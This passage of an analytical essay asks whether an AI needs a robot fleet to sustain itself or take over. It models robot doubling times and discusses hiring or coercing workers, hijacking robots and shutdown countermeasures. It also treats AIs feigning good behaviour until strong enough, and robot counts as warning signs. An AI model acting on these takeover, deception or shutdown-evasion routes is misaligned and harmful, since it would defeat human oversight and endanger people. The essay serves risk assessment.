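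The United States has tried to reduce its dependence on these robots. On 28 July 2026, its communications regulator banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids and quadrupeds. The ban doesn't apply to models already on sale, and The Straits Times' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI build-out* reports that the regulator will probably exempt many suppliers outside China. The regulator's concerns included spying, disrupted supplies and someone taking control of the robots remotely. American robot makers had lobbied for action for months, according to Semafor's *US bans import of new Chinese robots*.

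The ban will probably do little to slow world production. Lian Jye Su of Omdia told CNN that he expected a minimal effect overall because Chinese makers had modest hopes for the American market and many now look to Europe (Liu, 2026, *China's humanoid robots have been taking over the global market*). Unitree is more exposed than most, since it earned 44% of its main revenue abroad in 2025. Within the United States, the ban could leave factories short of robots for several years if Tesla, Figure and Boston Dynamics are slow to expand.

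This concentration makes a self-sufficient AI harder to achieve in any one country. The most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, while most humanoids and many of their parts come from China. An AI that controlled only one of these supply chains would have to rebuild the other. Even Tesla's American production depends partly on China. IT之家 reports that Musk has named limits on the supply of Chinese rare-earth magnets as an obstacle to building Optimus, along with the difficulty of making good hands.

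## Robots that build robots: how fast an automated industry could double

The production estimates for 2030 assume that people build and run the robot factories. If robots could do that work, and the work in the mines, steelworks and power plants that supply the factories, each batch of robots could help build a larger batch. The *robot doubling time* is the time it takes for the stock of robots and the machines that make them to double.

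Economies don't grow this way now, because there soon aren't enough workers to run extra machines. Binder argues that this is partly why people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and why most of the rest only replaces things that have worn out.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe what changes when machines can fully replace workers. Output then becomes

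Y = aK + bL

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and a and b are what each machine and each worker produces. If the output consists of more machines, a is simply how many machines one machine can build in a year. If the owners reinvest a share s of the output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate

g = sa − d

and doubles every 0.69/g years. No term for labour appears in this rate, so growth can continue even if the workforce never grows. The hard part is estimating a.

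### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar made two rough estimates in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Both assume today's physical technology and AI that can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time by comparing what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as those assets are worth. (Forethought prints both figures as billions rather than trillions, which must be a slip, but the ratio is the same.) The doubling time could be longer because complex factories often take more than a year to build and robot labour isn't free. But robots could run the factories day and night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor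 of two to four. Davidson and Hadshar settle on roughly a year or less.

The other estimate is of how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume it would also be twice as productive as the average worker, so it would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

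They consider five months too fast, mainly because of the factories. A robot's price today includes only a small part of the factory's cost, which the maker might spread over ten years of production. If the fleet doubled every year, each new factory would have to pay for itself in one year, making that part of the price ten times higher. Factories also take one to two years to build, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive, if it were possible at all. These problems largely disappear at a doubling time of two years, so the estimate rises to between one and two years. It then falls to about one year, because AI might do all the design and management work that now makes up perhaps half the cost of a robot.

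Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this second method, and they are probably right to. The $240,000 is what a worker's time is worth while workers are scarce and machines are plentiful. If robots were plentiful, an extra worker's time would be worth much less, because there wouldn't be enough machines for them to use. The factory method leaves out the power supply, which would have to double along with the factories, and power plants need much more capital for each dollar of output. Davidson and Hadshar expect the first real-world doublings to take "a few years".

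### Counting what every industry needs

Binder's 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* fills this gap with input-output tables, which track purchases between industries. He used American tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, and data on the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

He then replaced the workers with two extra industries, robots and computing. Each robot costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people, because it works around the clock. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and does the mental work of about 130 people.

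The calculation looks for a mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate without any of them running short. Each industry's output has to cover the materials that other industries use up, replacements for worn-out equipment, and new equipment for growth. If nobody consumes anything, this gives

(I − A − D)v = gBv

Here v is a list of the sizes of all the industries, and g is their growth rate. The other letters are tables with a row for each product and a column for each industry:

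- A is how much of the product the industry uses up per dollar of output.
- D is how much it needs each year to replace worn-out equipment.
- B is how much of the product it must own as equipment or buildings.
- I is the identity matrix, so Iv is just the total output.

The left side is what remains after running costs and replacements, and the right side is what growth requires. Here g is an eigenvalue and v is its eigenvector. For tables like these, only one value of g gives every industry a positive size. It is the fastest rate the whole economy can sustain, and economists call it the Von Neumann growth rate.

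An invented economy with only two industries, power and machinery, shows how this works. Suppose that:

- making one unit of machinery uses up 0.2 units of power
- producing one unit of power a year takes 5 units of machinery, and producing one unit of machinery a year takes 1
- a tenth of all machinery wears out each year.

To make 1 unit of machinery a year, this economy needs 1 unit of machinery in its factories and 0.2 units of power, which takes another 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit of machinery in its power plants. So 2 units of machinery produce 1 new unit a year. Replacing worn-out machinery takes 0.2 of the new unit, which leaves 0.8 for growth. The growth rate g is therefore 0.8/2 = 0.4 a year, and the economy doubles every 1.7 years. The eigenvector v is 0.2 units of power for every unit of machinery made.

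If the factories needed no power plants, they would grow at a rate of 0.9 a year and double in about nine months. Leaving the plants out of the calculation would therefore make growth look more than twice as fast as it is.

For the real tables, Binder found a growth rate of 0.56 a year, or a doubling every 1.2 years. This is the result he published in May 2026, after he had made his assumptions about robots and computers more realistic, which lowered the growth rates somewhat. It assumes that factories keep their present hours. Longer hours make growth faster:

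| How much factories run | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Doubling time if robots and computing cost 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| At full capacity within present shifts | 0.72 | 0.97 years | 1.7 years |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.79 | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the year | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 1.0 year |

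The last column bears on the gating claim because it shows that even if robots cost ten times as much, the doubling time would less than double. In the fastest-growing mix, robots are only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while construction is about 20% and machinery is 17%, sixteen times its present share. A lack of capable robots could stop the loop from starting, but once it was running, machinery, buildings and power would limit its speed more than robots would.

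The result doesn't depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the calculation in a simpler form, with free labour, for 18 rich countries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable, growth rates ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France.

### What slows it down

Binder then added several obstacles, one after another. The table shows how they affect growth with today's factory hours and with factories running around the clock.

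| Obstacles included so far | Growth, hours as now | Doubling time | Growth, around the clock | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and labour is free | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
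| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Delays matter a lot when everything else is growing fast, because a half-built factory ties up machinery that could be making more machinery. In the two-industry example, a six-month wait between making a machine and using it would cut growth from 0.4 to about 0.33 a year. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Since builders use materials gradually, an average wait of six months means about a year of construction, which is at the fast end of the range for most factories.

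Metals are a minor problem. Miners would have to dig poorer ores, but for most metals the extra cost would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Oil is a bigger problem, because doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would use 700 to 1,000 billion of the roughly 1,500 billion barrels still recoverable. So multiplying the stock by five with today's methods would be impossible.

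A growing industry would therefore have to switch to electricity fairly soon, or do great damage to the climate by burning gas and coal. With factories running around the clock and no construction delays, Binder estimates growth of 0.50 a year on nuclear power and 0.45 on solar power with four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.79 on fossil fuels. Binder agreed with a reader who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough for a reliable supply, so the solar figure is too high for an industry that runs through the night. In a later summary, Binder put the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one.

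### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

All these rates assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Compared with that mix, today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. In Binder's model of the transition, which keeps people's consumption at its present level, machinery and metal output doubles within months. Electricity grows the slowest of the key industries because it is already large and needs so much equipment. Binder estimates that electricity output would take about four years to double and about two more to double again.

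The number of robots would rise much faster, since it starts near zero. If factories run around the clock, the model gives more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. So if the model is right, a fully automated economy could build, in about four years, the 16 million slow robots that might replace the workers who sustain AI. Electricity output would also grow faster with these longer hours, doubling in about 2.4 years.

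Stripping old buildings and equipment for parts would save only a few months. People still need most of what the existing equipment produces, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

### Faster methods, and the limits of energy

Binder thinks the one-year doubling time is too cautious because it is based on production methods designed around human workers. A factory without people needs no offices or payroll software, and its vehicles need no cabs. Removing such things and building as fast as today's best construction projects would raise the growth rate to about 0.88 per year.

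Cheap robots would make some old, labour-intensive methods attractive again. A steel mill in 1947 employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery for each tonne of steel. Machines could also be less durable. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would do most of its work after it had become a tiny part of the economy, so a cheaper one that lasts ten years might be better. Binder combines these changes and gets doubling times of four to eight months. The saving on offices is fairly certain, but nobody knows how much cheaper machines could become before they broke down too often.

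Energy would limit growth more than any other industry. An industry's *payback time* is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use up. The whole economy can't grow faster than 1 divided by the longest payback time. Iron and steel have a payback time of about 19 days, but solar power's is 1.6 years, which alone limits growth to 0.64 a year.

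Today's solar panels contain a lot of material so that they can survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder sketched a solar grid built to last only one year, using as little material as possible, and calculated that it could double in roughly ten days to three weeks. This estimate deserves little weight as a forecast, because the design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody makes on a large scale yet, and Binder says that robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to speed up than energy.

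Forethought derives a similarly fast limit from biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which shows that things with brains can copy themselves quickly. But the comparison is imperfect because an automated industry would have to produce its own inputs and build chip factories, whereas rats eat food that already exists.

### A chip engineer's much slower estimate

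An engineer who develops AI systems for Samsung's chip manufacturing in the United States has a very different view. If AI could suddenly do all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoids arrived with it, the engineer estimates, world chip output would grow by about 8.4% to 9.1% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 7%. Output of the most advanced chips would grow by 16.8% to 18.2% a year, instead of 14%. Even at 18.2%, advanced chip output would take about four years to double.

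The engineer reasons that labour doesn't limit chipmaking, since leading fabs need people mainly for maintenance and new technicians need at most two years of training. An ASML lithography machine takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and ASML's suppliers can't expand quickly either. Engineers also need many batches of wafers, each taking months, to find out why chips fail. Concrete also takes about a month to reach full strength.

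The engineer's estimate and Binder's conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. A fab takes two to four years to build, so one started tomorrow would hardly affect output in the next two or three years. Binder also expects a slow start. In his model, electricity output can't double within the first two years, even if people reinvest everything beyond their present consumption.

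The engineer also assumes that ASML and its suppliers will keep expanding slowly, while Binder assumes that robots do all the work at those firms too and that investment in them is heavy. Under Binder's assumptions, long construction times mean that more investment is needed, but they don't cap growth. If an economy grew at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year and fabs took three years to build, it would have to start about 4.5 fabs for every one that opened. That would be a huge burden if fabs were most of the economy, but computing is a very small part of the economy Binder models.

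The engineer's objection still has some merit. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted that money alone could rapidly expand an industry as complex as chipmaking, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder was sceptical, but he hadn't looked at chips in detail and admitted that the problem might not show up in the tables, because they group chipmaking into a larger industry. His method also assumes that doubling an industry's inputs doubles its output, but engineers at a new fab may spend a year or two learning how to make most of the chips work. The figures assume a speed-up of 20% to 30%, which the engineer describes as ultimately a guess.

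A chip shortage could slow an industrial explosion while leaving enough computing for a robot fleet that only kept AI running. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million human-level minds, if AI software were as efficient as the brain. This capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years, far faster than chip output, presumably because designs improved and AI took a growing share of production. If each robot working around the clock needed one such mind, those chips could control about 10 million robots. That is within the range of fleets that might sustain today's AI, but far short of the hundreds of millions in Binder's eighth year. The brain comparison is very uncertain, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain span a factor of 10,000.

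### If a few tasks still need people

Binder's results assume that machines can do all the work. In a note accompanying *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, and Binder makes a similar point when he describes the usual forecasts of slow growth as, in effect, predictions that full automation won't happen, which he says "may be right".

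Binder also argues that a few exceptions wouldn't matter much. Suppose workers divide their time equally among 20 tasks, and robots take over 19 of them. Everyone can then move to the remaining task and do 20 times as much of it, so output can grow 20-fold before workers run short again. More generally, if people still do a share u of the work, and no task can substitute for another, output can grow by a factor of 1/u:

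| Work that still needs people | Possible growth in output | Number of doublings | Time at 1.5 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5-fold | 2.3 | 3.5 years |
| 5% | 20-fold | 4.3 | 6.5 years |
| 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 | 10 years |

Binder expects AI to have automated the last tasks by the time an economy has grown 20-fold. But a shortage of workers for the remaining jobs might limit growth sooner. An accountant who loses a job to AI can't immediately repair transformers, and may not want to move to the Andes to work in a mine.

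Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a theory of growth around such exceptions, which they call weak links. In their model, every task is essential, so even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. If automation continues as it has since 1950, they find that growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

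*Weak links* describes automation so far well, with engineers building one machine for one task. It may fit general-purpose robots less well, because they could take over many tasks at about the same time. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, attributes nearly all of the disagreement to when such robots arrive. It forecasts them around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. After that, it predicts that weak links such as energy will matter more than labour. It also notes that some of Jones's examples, such as caring for a patient with dementia, aren't needed for industrial expansion. The weak links that matter for the loop are jobs such as replacing a corroded pipe or finding a fault in a vacuum pump.

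Jones and Tonetti's dates are shaky because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". Their basic point, that the explosion needs nearly complete automation, still agrees with Binder's model. But the input-output tables can't show when that will happen.

An economy that still needs people for 5% of its work can grow to 20 times what those people could produce by themselves, but without any people it would produce nothing. A self-sufficient AI would therefore have to automate the last 5% as well.

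### An AI-run industry without world trade

Binder's model has no foreign trade, but his tables come from the United States, which imports a great deal. In effect, they treat an imported lithography machine as if American factories had made it with the usual methods for machinery. An AI that controlled only one region would have to build the industries that region lacked or do without them.

An industry with no people to support could reinvest everything it produced, which in Binder's estimates shortens the doubling time from 2.2 years to 1.2 with factories running around the clock. If the people in a region were gone, the industry could also use the machinery that once made consumer goods and salvage metal from empty buildings. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and nearly all of it is still in use.

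Size would be a bigger problem. The model assumes that an economy a thousandth of the size would work just as well. The buildings, equipment and infrastructure in Binder's American data are worth about $34 trillion, so a copy at a thousandth of the size would have about $34 billion worth. One advanced chip factory costs $10 billion to $25 billion. A small AI-run industry couldn't afford one as well as the mines, steelworks and power plants it needs, so it would have to make cruder chips or rely on old ones while it grew.

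Some of the materials robots need come from very few places. The strongest motor magnets need dysprosium to withstand heat, and most of it comes from southern China and Myanmar. Ferrite magnets don't need it, but they have only about a tenth of the magnetic energy, so robots would need bulkier motors. Aluminium can replace copper more easily, since it makes motors only about 1.3 times larger. Substitutes like these would probably slow the rate at which robots could build more robots, but not stop them from doing so.

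The starting number of robots could matter as much as the growth rate. The table shows how long it would take to reach 2.8 million fast robots, the smaller of the two fleets that might replace ten million workers.

| Robots at the start | Doublings needed | Doubling every 6 months | Every 1.2 years | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 6 years | 14 years | 23 years |
| 100,000 | 4.8 | 2.4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
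| 1 million | 1.5 | 9 months | 1.8 years | 3 years |

An AI that began with a million robots could have its full fleet well before its chips wore out, while one that began with 1,000 would probably have to ration its computing for a decade or more. The times in the top row are also optimistic, because they assume the loop is already complete. A thousand robots couldn't run every mine, refinery and factory needed to make another robot, so at first they would depend on salvaged parts, and their numbers could grow only as long as those parts lasted.

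## Getting physical work done without a robot fleet

An AI that began with a thousand robots might take 6 to 23 years to build its full fleet. It could avoid much of that wait if people did the work, if it took control of robots that companies had already built, or if it invented a completely different kind of machine. If any of these is realistic, a shortage of robots may not be what holds the AI back.

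### Working through people

The philosopher Toby Ord calls it a "major misconception" that an AI would need robots to seize control. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*, he points out that the most damaging people in history weren't the strongest. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan used words, which an AI can also produce, to convince millions of others to fight for them.

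These examples show that a ruler needs little physical strength. But Stalin's power stations would have stopped without workers, and so would an AI's. Ord's point therefore counts against the idea that an AI needs robots to take power, but leaves open whether it needs them to run an industry without people.

Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, considers AI's lack of a body the best counterargument to the idea that it could take over the world. He replies in *The Adolescence of Technology* that people already do plenty of things on behalf of someone they have never met, and that AIs could manipulate or pay large numbers of people.

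RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks and advertises more than 787,000 profiles. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent that hires someone gains all of that person's physical abilities, such as driving and moving objects.

So far, there is little evidence of AIs using the site this way. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings and found that about a third came through software interfaces, though a person could still have been behind them. Only 37 listings were marked as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker as hired. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, reports that 72 of the 779 listings in a later study carried an "AI agent" label that nobody could verify. The site's founder told him that most listings come from people who run or use agents.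 iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) reports that about half of the listings are errands that someone has to do in person. In one, an artist paid $70 for someone to hold a sign in Budapest for two hours.

An AI could get physical work done by buying goods and services instead of recruiting workers itself. An electricity bill covers the work of power-plant staff, and the price of a chip covers the work of miners and fab technicians. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent servers and hold property for an AI, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognise the danger. Workers further down the supply chain wouldn't need to know who the customer was. This is probably the easiest way round a shortage of robots, but it works only while the human economy keeps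 running and people keep selling to the AI.

### How many people it would take

AI could also get more out of each worker. Forethought describes manual workers who carry phones or other sensors, so that an AI can watch what they do and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

- Better advice might double what the average worker produces. The best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
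- Better planning might triple what the average firm produces, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average one.
- People who lose their desk jobs to AI might double the number of manual workers.

These gains multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to 10. Even 10 may be too high, because top firms probably have better workers and machines as well as better plans, so the first two gains partly overlap, and advice alone can't supply the machines. Davidson and Hadshar present the analysis as a rough note and say they are uncertain about the size of these gains.

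The third gain comes from adding workers, so it also doesn't reduce the number of people an AI needs. Without it, each worker produces at most six times as much. The table applies this limit to the ten million workers who might sustain today's AI.

| Share of the work that machines take over | People needed at today's productivity | People needed if each produces six times as much |
|---|---|---|
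| None | 10 million | 1.7 million |
| 95% | 500,000 | 83,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 17,000 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 1,700 |

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra asked about an AI population that relied on a thousand unskilled people who wore head cameras and took instructions through earpieces. Lee agreed that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but hoped people wouldn't put up with it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects a similar stage, in which superintelligent AIs might coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones, according to Rodriguez's summary for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

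The table supports Cotra's guess of thousands of people, rather than Lee's tens of millions, only if machines do nearly all the work. The 95% to 99% automation that Lee expects would leave 17,000 to 500,000 people. Travel time, which guidance through an earpiece can't reduce, pushes the number towards the upper end. If a million small sites each needed one hour of work and three hours of driving a week, they would occupy about 100,000 full-time workers.

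The number of people an AI needs affects how it could get them to cooperate. Cotra said that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced people or "willing defectors" becomes a serious concern. Coercing 100,000 people in dozens of countries would be much harder to hide, though paying them might not be.

People can therefore do the last and most difficult part of a robot fleet's work much more easily than they can do all of it. This would still help an AI a great deal, because if people handled the loose cables and rusted bolts, the AI could manage with robots that had poor hands and broke down fairly often.

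### Robots that others own

Amodei also points out that AIs could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars. A similar risk, that someone could take control of robots remotely, was one reason for the American ban on new foreign humanoids.

Many of today's robots would be of limited use, however. A self-driving car can carry a pump to a power plant but can't install it, and a welding arm bolted to a factory floor can do little except weld. Only about 4,000 of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to factories and warehouses.

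Even with better robots, a rogue AI that could command a robot would have far less control over it than the owner has. To keep using the robot, the AI would also need electricity, spare parts, someone to fit them, and a way to stop the owner from switching it off. Most humanoids need charging every few hours, so an owner could stop most of a hijacked fleet within an afternoon by cutting power to the chargers.

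Without repairs, the fleet would also shrink quickly. Suppose each robot worked nonstop and broke down once every 1,000 hours on average, the minimum in Shanghai's draft standard. Just over a third would still be running after six weeks, 11% after three months and about 1% after six months. The real decline might be slower, since the standard counts some minor faults as breakdowns, but an AI that only had access to the robots would have a few months at most to turn that access into something more lasting.

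These safeguards work only if people notice the problem and are willing to act. Karnofsky thinks an AI might not have to hijack anything, because companies will put AIs in charge of large numbers of robots to make money. AIs with hostile goals could behave well until they were strong enough to act together. He accepts that people could hinder these AIs by switching off servers, but he expects a large population of them to find some property where they were safe from shutdown and expand from there.

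Whether a company could take back control of its robots would depend largely on which jobs people still did. If human technicians still repaired the robots and human operators still ran the power plants, the company could shut down its fleet and restart it under different control. If robots did that work too, the company could still cut the power, but it might be unable to get its mine or factory working again. The more an economy relied on the fleet, the more damage a shutdown would do and the longer people might hesitate to order one. An AI that only had access to the fleet could gradually gain as much control over it as an owner would have.

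People might be able to intervene earlier. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that by the time an AI is piloting robots against people, it has already done many things it wasn't supposed to do. He therefore emphasizes computer security much more than robots.

An AI that took over other people's robots would not have to build its own fleet, but someone would still have to build those robots. The number of capable robots in the world would therefore still matter.

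### Microscopic and biological machines

Cotra thinks an AI might do without a robot fleet by directing people and a few robots in laboratory research to develop tiny self-replicating machines. Bacteria are the main evidence that machines like these are possible. Some can double in hours, and they are made mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Forethought gives a general engineering reason to expect small machines to multiply quickly. A smaller object has more surface for its volume, so it can absorb material faster for each gram it has to build.

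If such machines could make whatever an AI needed, the AI could do without gearboxes, humanoid factories and perhaps even chip fabs. But bacteria make only more bacteria and the substances they secrete, and nobody has shown how to use them to build a working transformer. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that tiny machines might be programmed to stop copying themselves and start building more complex ones, or might take instructions from an AI, but concede that something as simple as a bacterium may not be able to do this.

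The AI would also need something to run on. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* assumes that an AI's computations can't move into biological material, in which case the AI would still need a supply of chips. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagined AIs eventually running inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines, but only after the AIs had gone far beyond today's science.

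The timing is even less certain. Forethought places nanotechnology after fully automated robot factories and notes that some research can't speed up until there is more equipment for experiments, but says AI might develop nanotechnology sooner. Lee thinks a smart enough AI would probably work something out, but that it could plausibly take decades. Cotra finds it hard to justify a very low probability that this path comes first.

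Their disagreement is mostly about how far intelligence can replace experiments. An AI that could predict how a new molecule would behave might need only a few laboratories and a few months. One that had to test thousands of designs would need many more laboratories, and people or robots to work in them. Of the alternatives here, only tiny machines could make ordinary robots permanently unnecessary, but they have the least evidence behind them.

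### Destroying is easier than producing

An industry works only while all its essential parts work, so someone who wants to stop it has to break just one. If it has 100 essential parts, and each has an independent 99% chance of surviving a crisis, the chance that they all survive is only 37%.

Amodei also distinguishes destruction from seizing power. To seize power, an actor has to become stronger than everyone who might resist. Destruction can take much less strength if an attack is harder to defend against than to carry out.

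Humanity could survive a catastrophe that an AI without robots could not, though the AI might keep running for a while on salvaged equipment and supplies. Vermeer, part of the RAND team that studied extinction, writes in Scientific American that some people would most likely survive even if an AI somehow launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. He also calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, while a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But 800,000 scattered survivors, few of them chip engineers, couldn't replace the ten million workers who might sustain today's AI.

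This greatly weakens the claim that AI can't do catastrophic harm without robots. The remaining obstacle is deterrence, since an AI that destroyed the workforce that keeps it running would also destroy itself. AI Impacts calls this a form of "murder-suicide" and points out that people sometimes commit it. Deterrence works only on an AI that plans for its own survival and understands what it depends on. Amodei gives the example of an AI that concludes it is playing a video game whose goal is to defeat all other players. Such an AI might not consider its need for electricity.

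AI Impacts replies that an AI indifferent to its own survival would have less reason to seize resources. That reply doesn't address Amodei's example, where the AI attacks because it is confused, or an AI that cares more about some goal than about its own survival.

The claim about growth holds up better. A tenfold increase in output from AI-directed workers would be a huge change, but it is only a little over three doublings. After that, growth would need more workers, and the human population can't double every year or two. How far an AI-run industry could expand would still depend on robots or some substitute for them.

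The claim about survival is the strongest, because an AI could not rely on hired workers if humans died out. To outlast people, it would need robots that could maintain themselves and its hardware, or some very different technology that could do the same.

### Ruling people while depending on them

An AI could take power long before robots could replace the people doing its essential physical work. Those people would have some leverage because they could strike. But the power plants that run data centres also supply homes, hospitals and water pumps, so a strike against the AI would hurt the strikers' families. Workers in many countries would have to act together, while the AI could threaten some and offer others a better deal. Shulman suggests assuming that an AI would be at least as good at power politics as effective human politicians. Still, an AI that needed skilled technicians would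 have a reason to keep them alive and reasonably willing to work.

That reason might not last, because an AI in control could order people to build robot factories openly, without having to find a profitable use for the robots. It could also take its time, since, as Existential Risk Observatory argues, people who had lost control would probably not get it back. In this scenario the takeover comes before the robots, which is why Cotra warns against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI before putting safety measures in place.

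## Whether robot deployment should be tracked as a warning sign

If people shouldn't wait until an AI is obviously self-sufficient, they need to measure something that changes earlier. Robots are an attractive choice because they are physical objects, so counting them is easier than measuring an AI's abilities or discovering its goals.

### What a warning sign has to do

A useful indicator has to change well before the danger arrives. If the number of robots doubles at a steady rate, the warning time is

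W = T × log₂(D/A)

where T is the doubling time, D is the number that would be dangerous, and A is the number that sets off the alarm. Suppose the danger point is 2.8 million fast robots, the smaller of the two fleets that might replace the people who sustain AI. Suppose also that the number of working robots doubles every seven months, as humanoid production recently has. An alarm at a million robots would then come only ten months ahead. An alarm at 100,000 would come almost three years ahead, or two years if the doubling time fell to five months.

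Outsiders also have to be able to measure the indicator, and a rise has to mean roughly the same thing each time. It won't if a dancing robot counts the same as one that repairs pumps. Finally, somebody with the power to act has to decide in advance what to do at each level. Otherwise people will argue about whether each new figure matters.

### Counting robots or counting people

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee called humanoids "a canary in the coal mine". Specialised robots can multiply without making people dispensable, because somebody still has to bring them parts and repair them. If humanoids could replace people directly in a growing share of jobs, the last few percent of human work would be disappearing too, and Lee could imagine the share reaching 100% after a decade or so. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential.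 He would also watch what the robots cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in their numbers would suggest to him that his forecast was too slow, even if the robots weren't very good.

Cotra wants to track how many people AI still needs as machines of any kind take over more of the work, and she cares less about the shape of the robots. She suggested starting with a study of how physically automated TSMC and the power industry are now.

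Cotra's number tracks the danger more closely than Lee's, but it can rise even as AI becomes less dependent on people. If the number of AI chips quadrupled while the number of workers needed per chip halved, the total workforce behind AI would double. A better measure would be the smallest workforce that could sustain an AI population of fixed size.

Lee's number is available now, but it depends on what buyers want robots for. Melonee Wise, a former chief product officer at Agility Robotics, thinks demand is a bigger problem than manufacturing, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. Shipments could therefore rise or fall with demand from theme parks, for example, without any change in how much industrial work robots do.

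Cotra also wants to graph the quality of robot hands and the rate at which companies make humanoids. Hand quality is harder to measure. Counting joints isn't enough, because a hand that wears out in a month isn't much use in a mine. Cost per grasp might be a better measure. The $16,000 Wuji hand, rated for 300,000 grasps, costs about five cents a grasp. Production volume is another clue, and AgiBot's spin-off AgiLink has made more than 15,000 hands, according to City News Service.

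Even a good graph could be falsely reassuring. Cotra asked whether someone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, or whether nobody knows how. If money is the only obstacle, the line might stay flat for years and then jump once great hands become profitable.

### Asking forecasters

*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, an essay published in the newsletter Multiplier in April 2026, makes the broadest case for tracking. It argues that AI can't sustain a takeover without robots, so progress in robotics helps show how close a takeover might be. It suggests that the abilities that matter most for safety are dexterity, working for long periods without help, self-repair and coordination in swarms. It also cites a finding by Epoch AI that the largest models for robot manipulation are trained with only about 1% as much computing power as the largest AI models in other fields.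 The essay infers that data is the main limit, and that this could change quickly as companies deploy more robots.

Robots that only collect data would then count as an early sign of progress, although they do no useful work yet. But the essay mostly lists questions for others to research, and it doesn't propose thresholds or say who should respond to them.

Forecasts can change before robot deployment does. Denain and Rivière released a series of questions with Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions into one estimate. The forecaster exmateriae, who announced the series there, has written several questions about robots. The table shows the estimates in early December 2026.

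| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When could general-purpose robots build a small house without human help? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| What share of the world's precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |
| Will an army deploy 5,000 four-legged robots in an active conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |

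The house question is probably the most useful, because construction is among the least automated work that AI depends on. A $500 billion project would be an even earlier sign, since the money would come before the robots. The reducer question is about which country controls the supply, and that could change without any factory becoming more automated.

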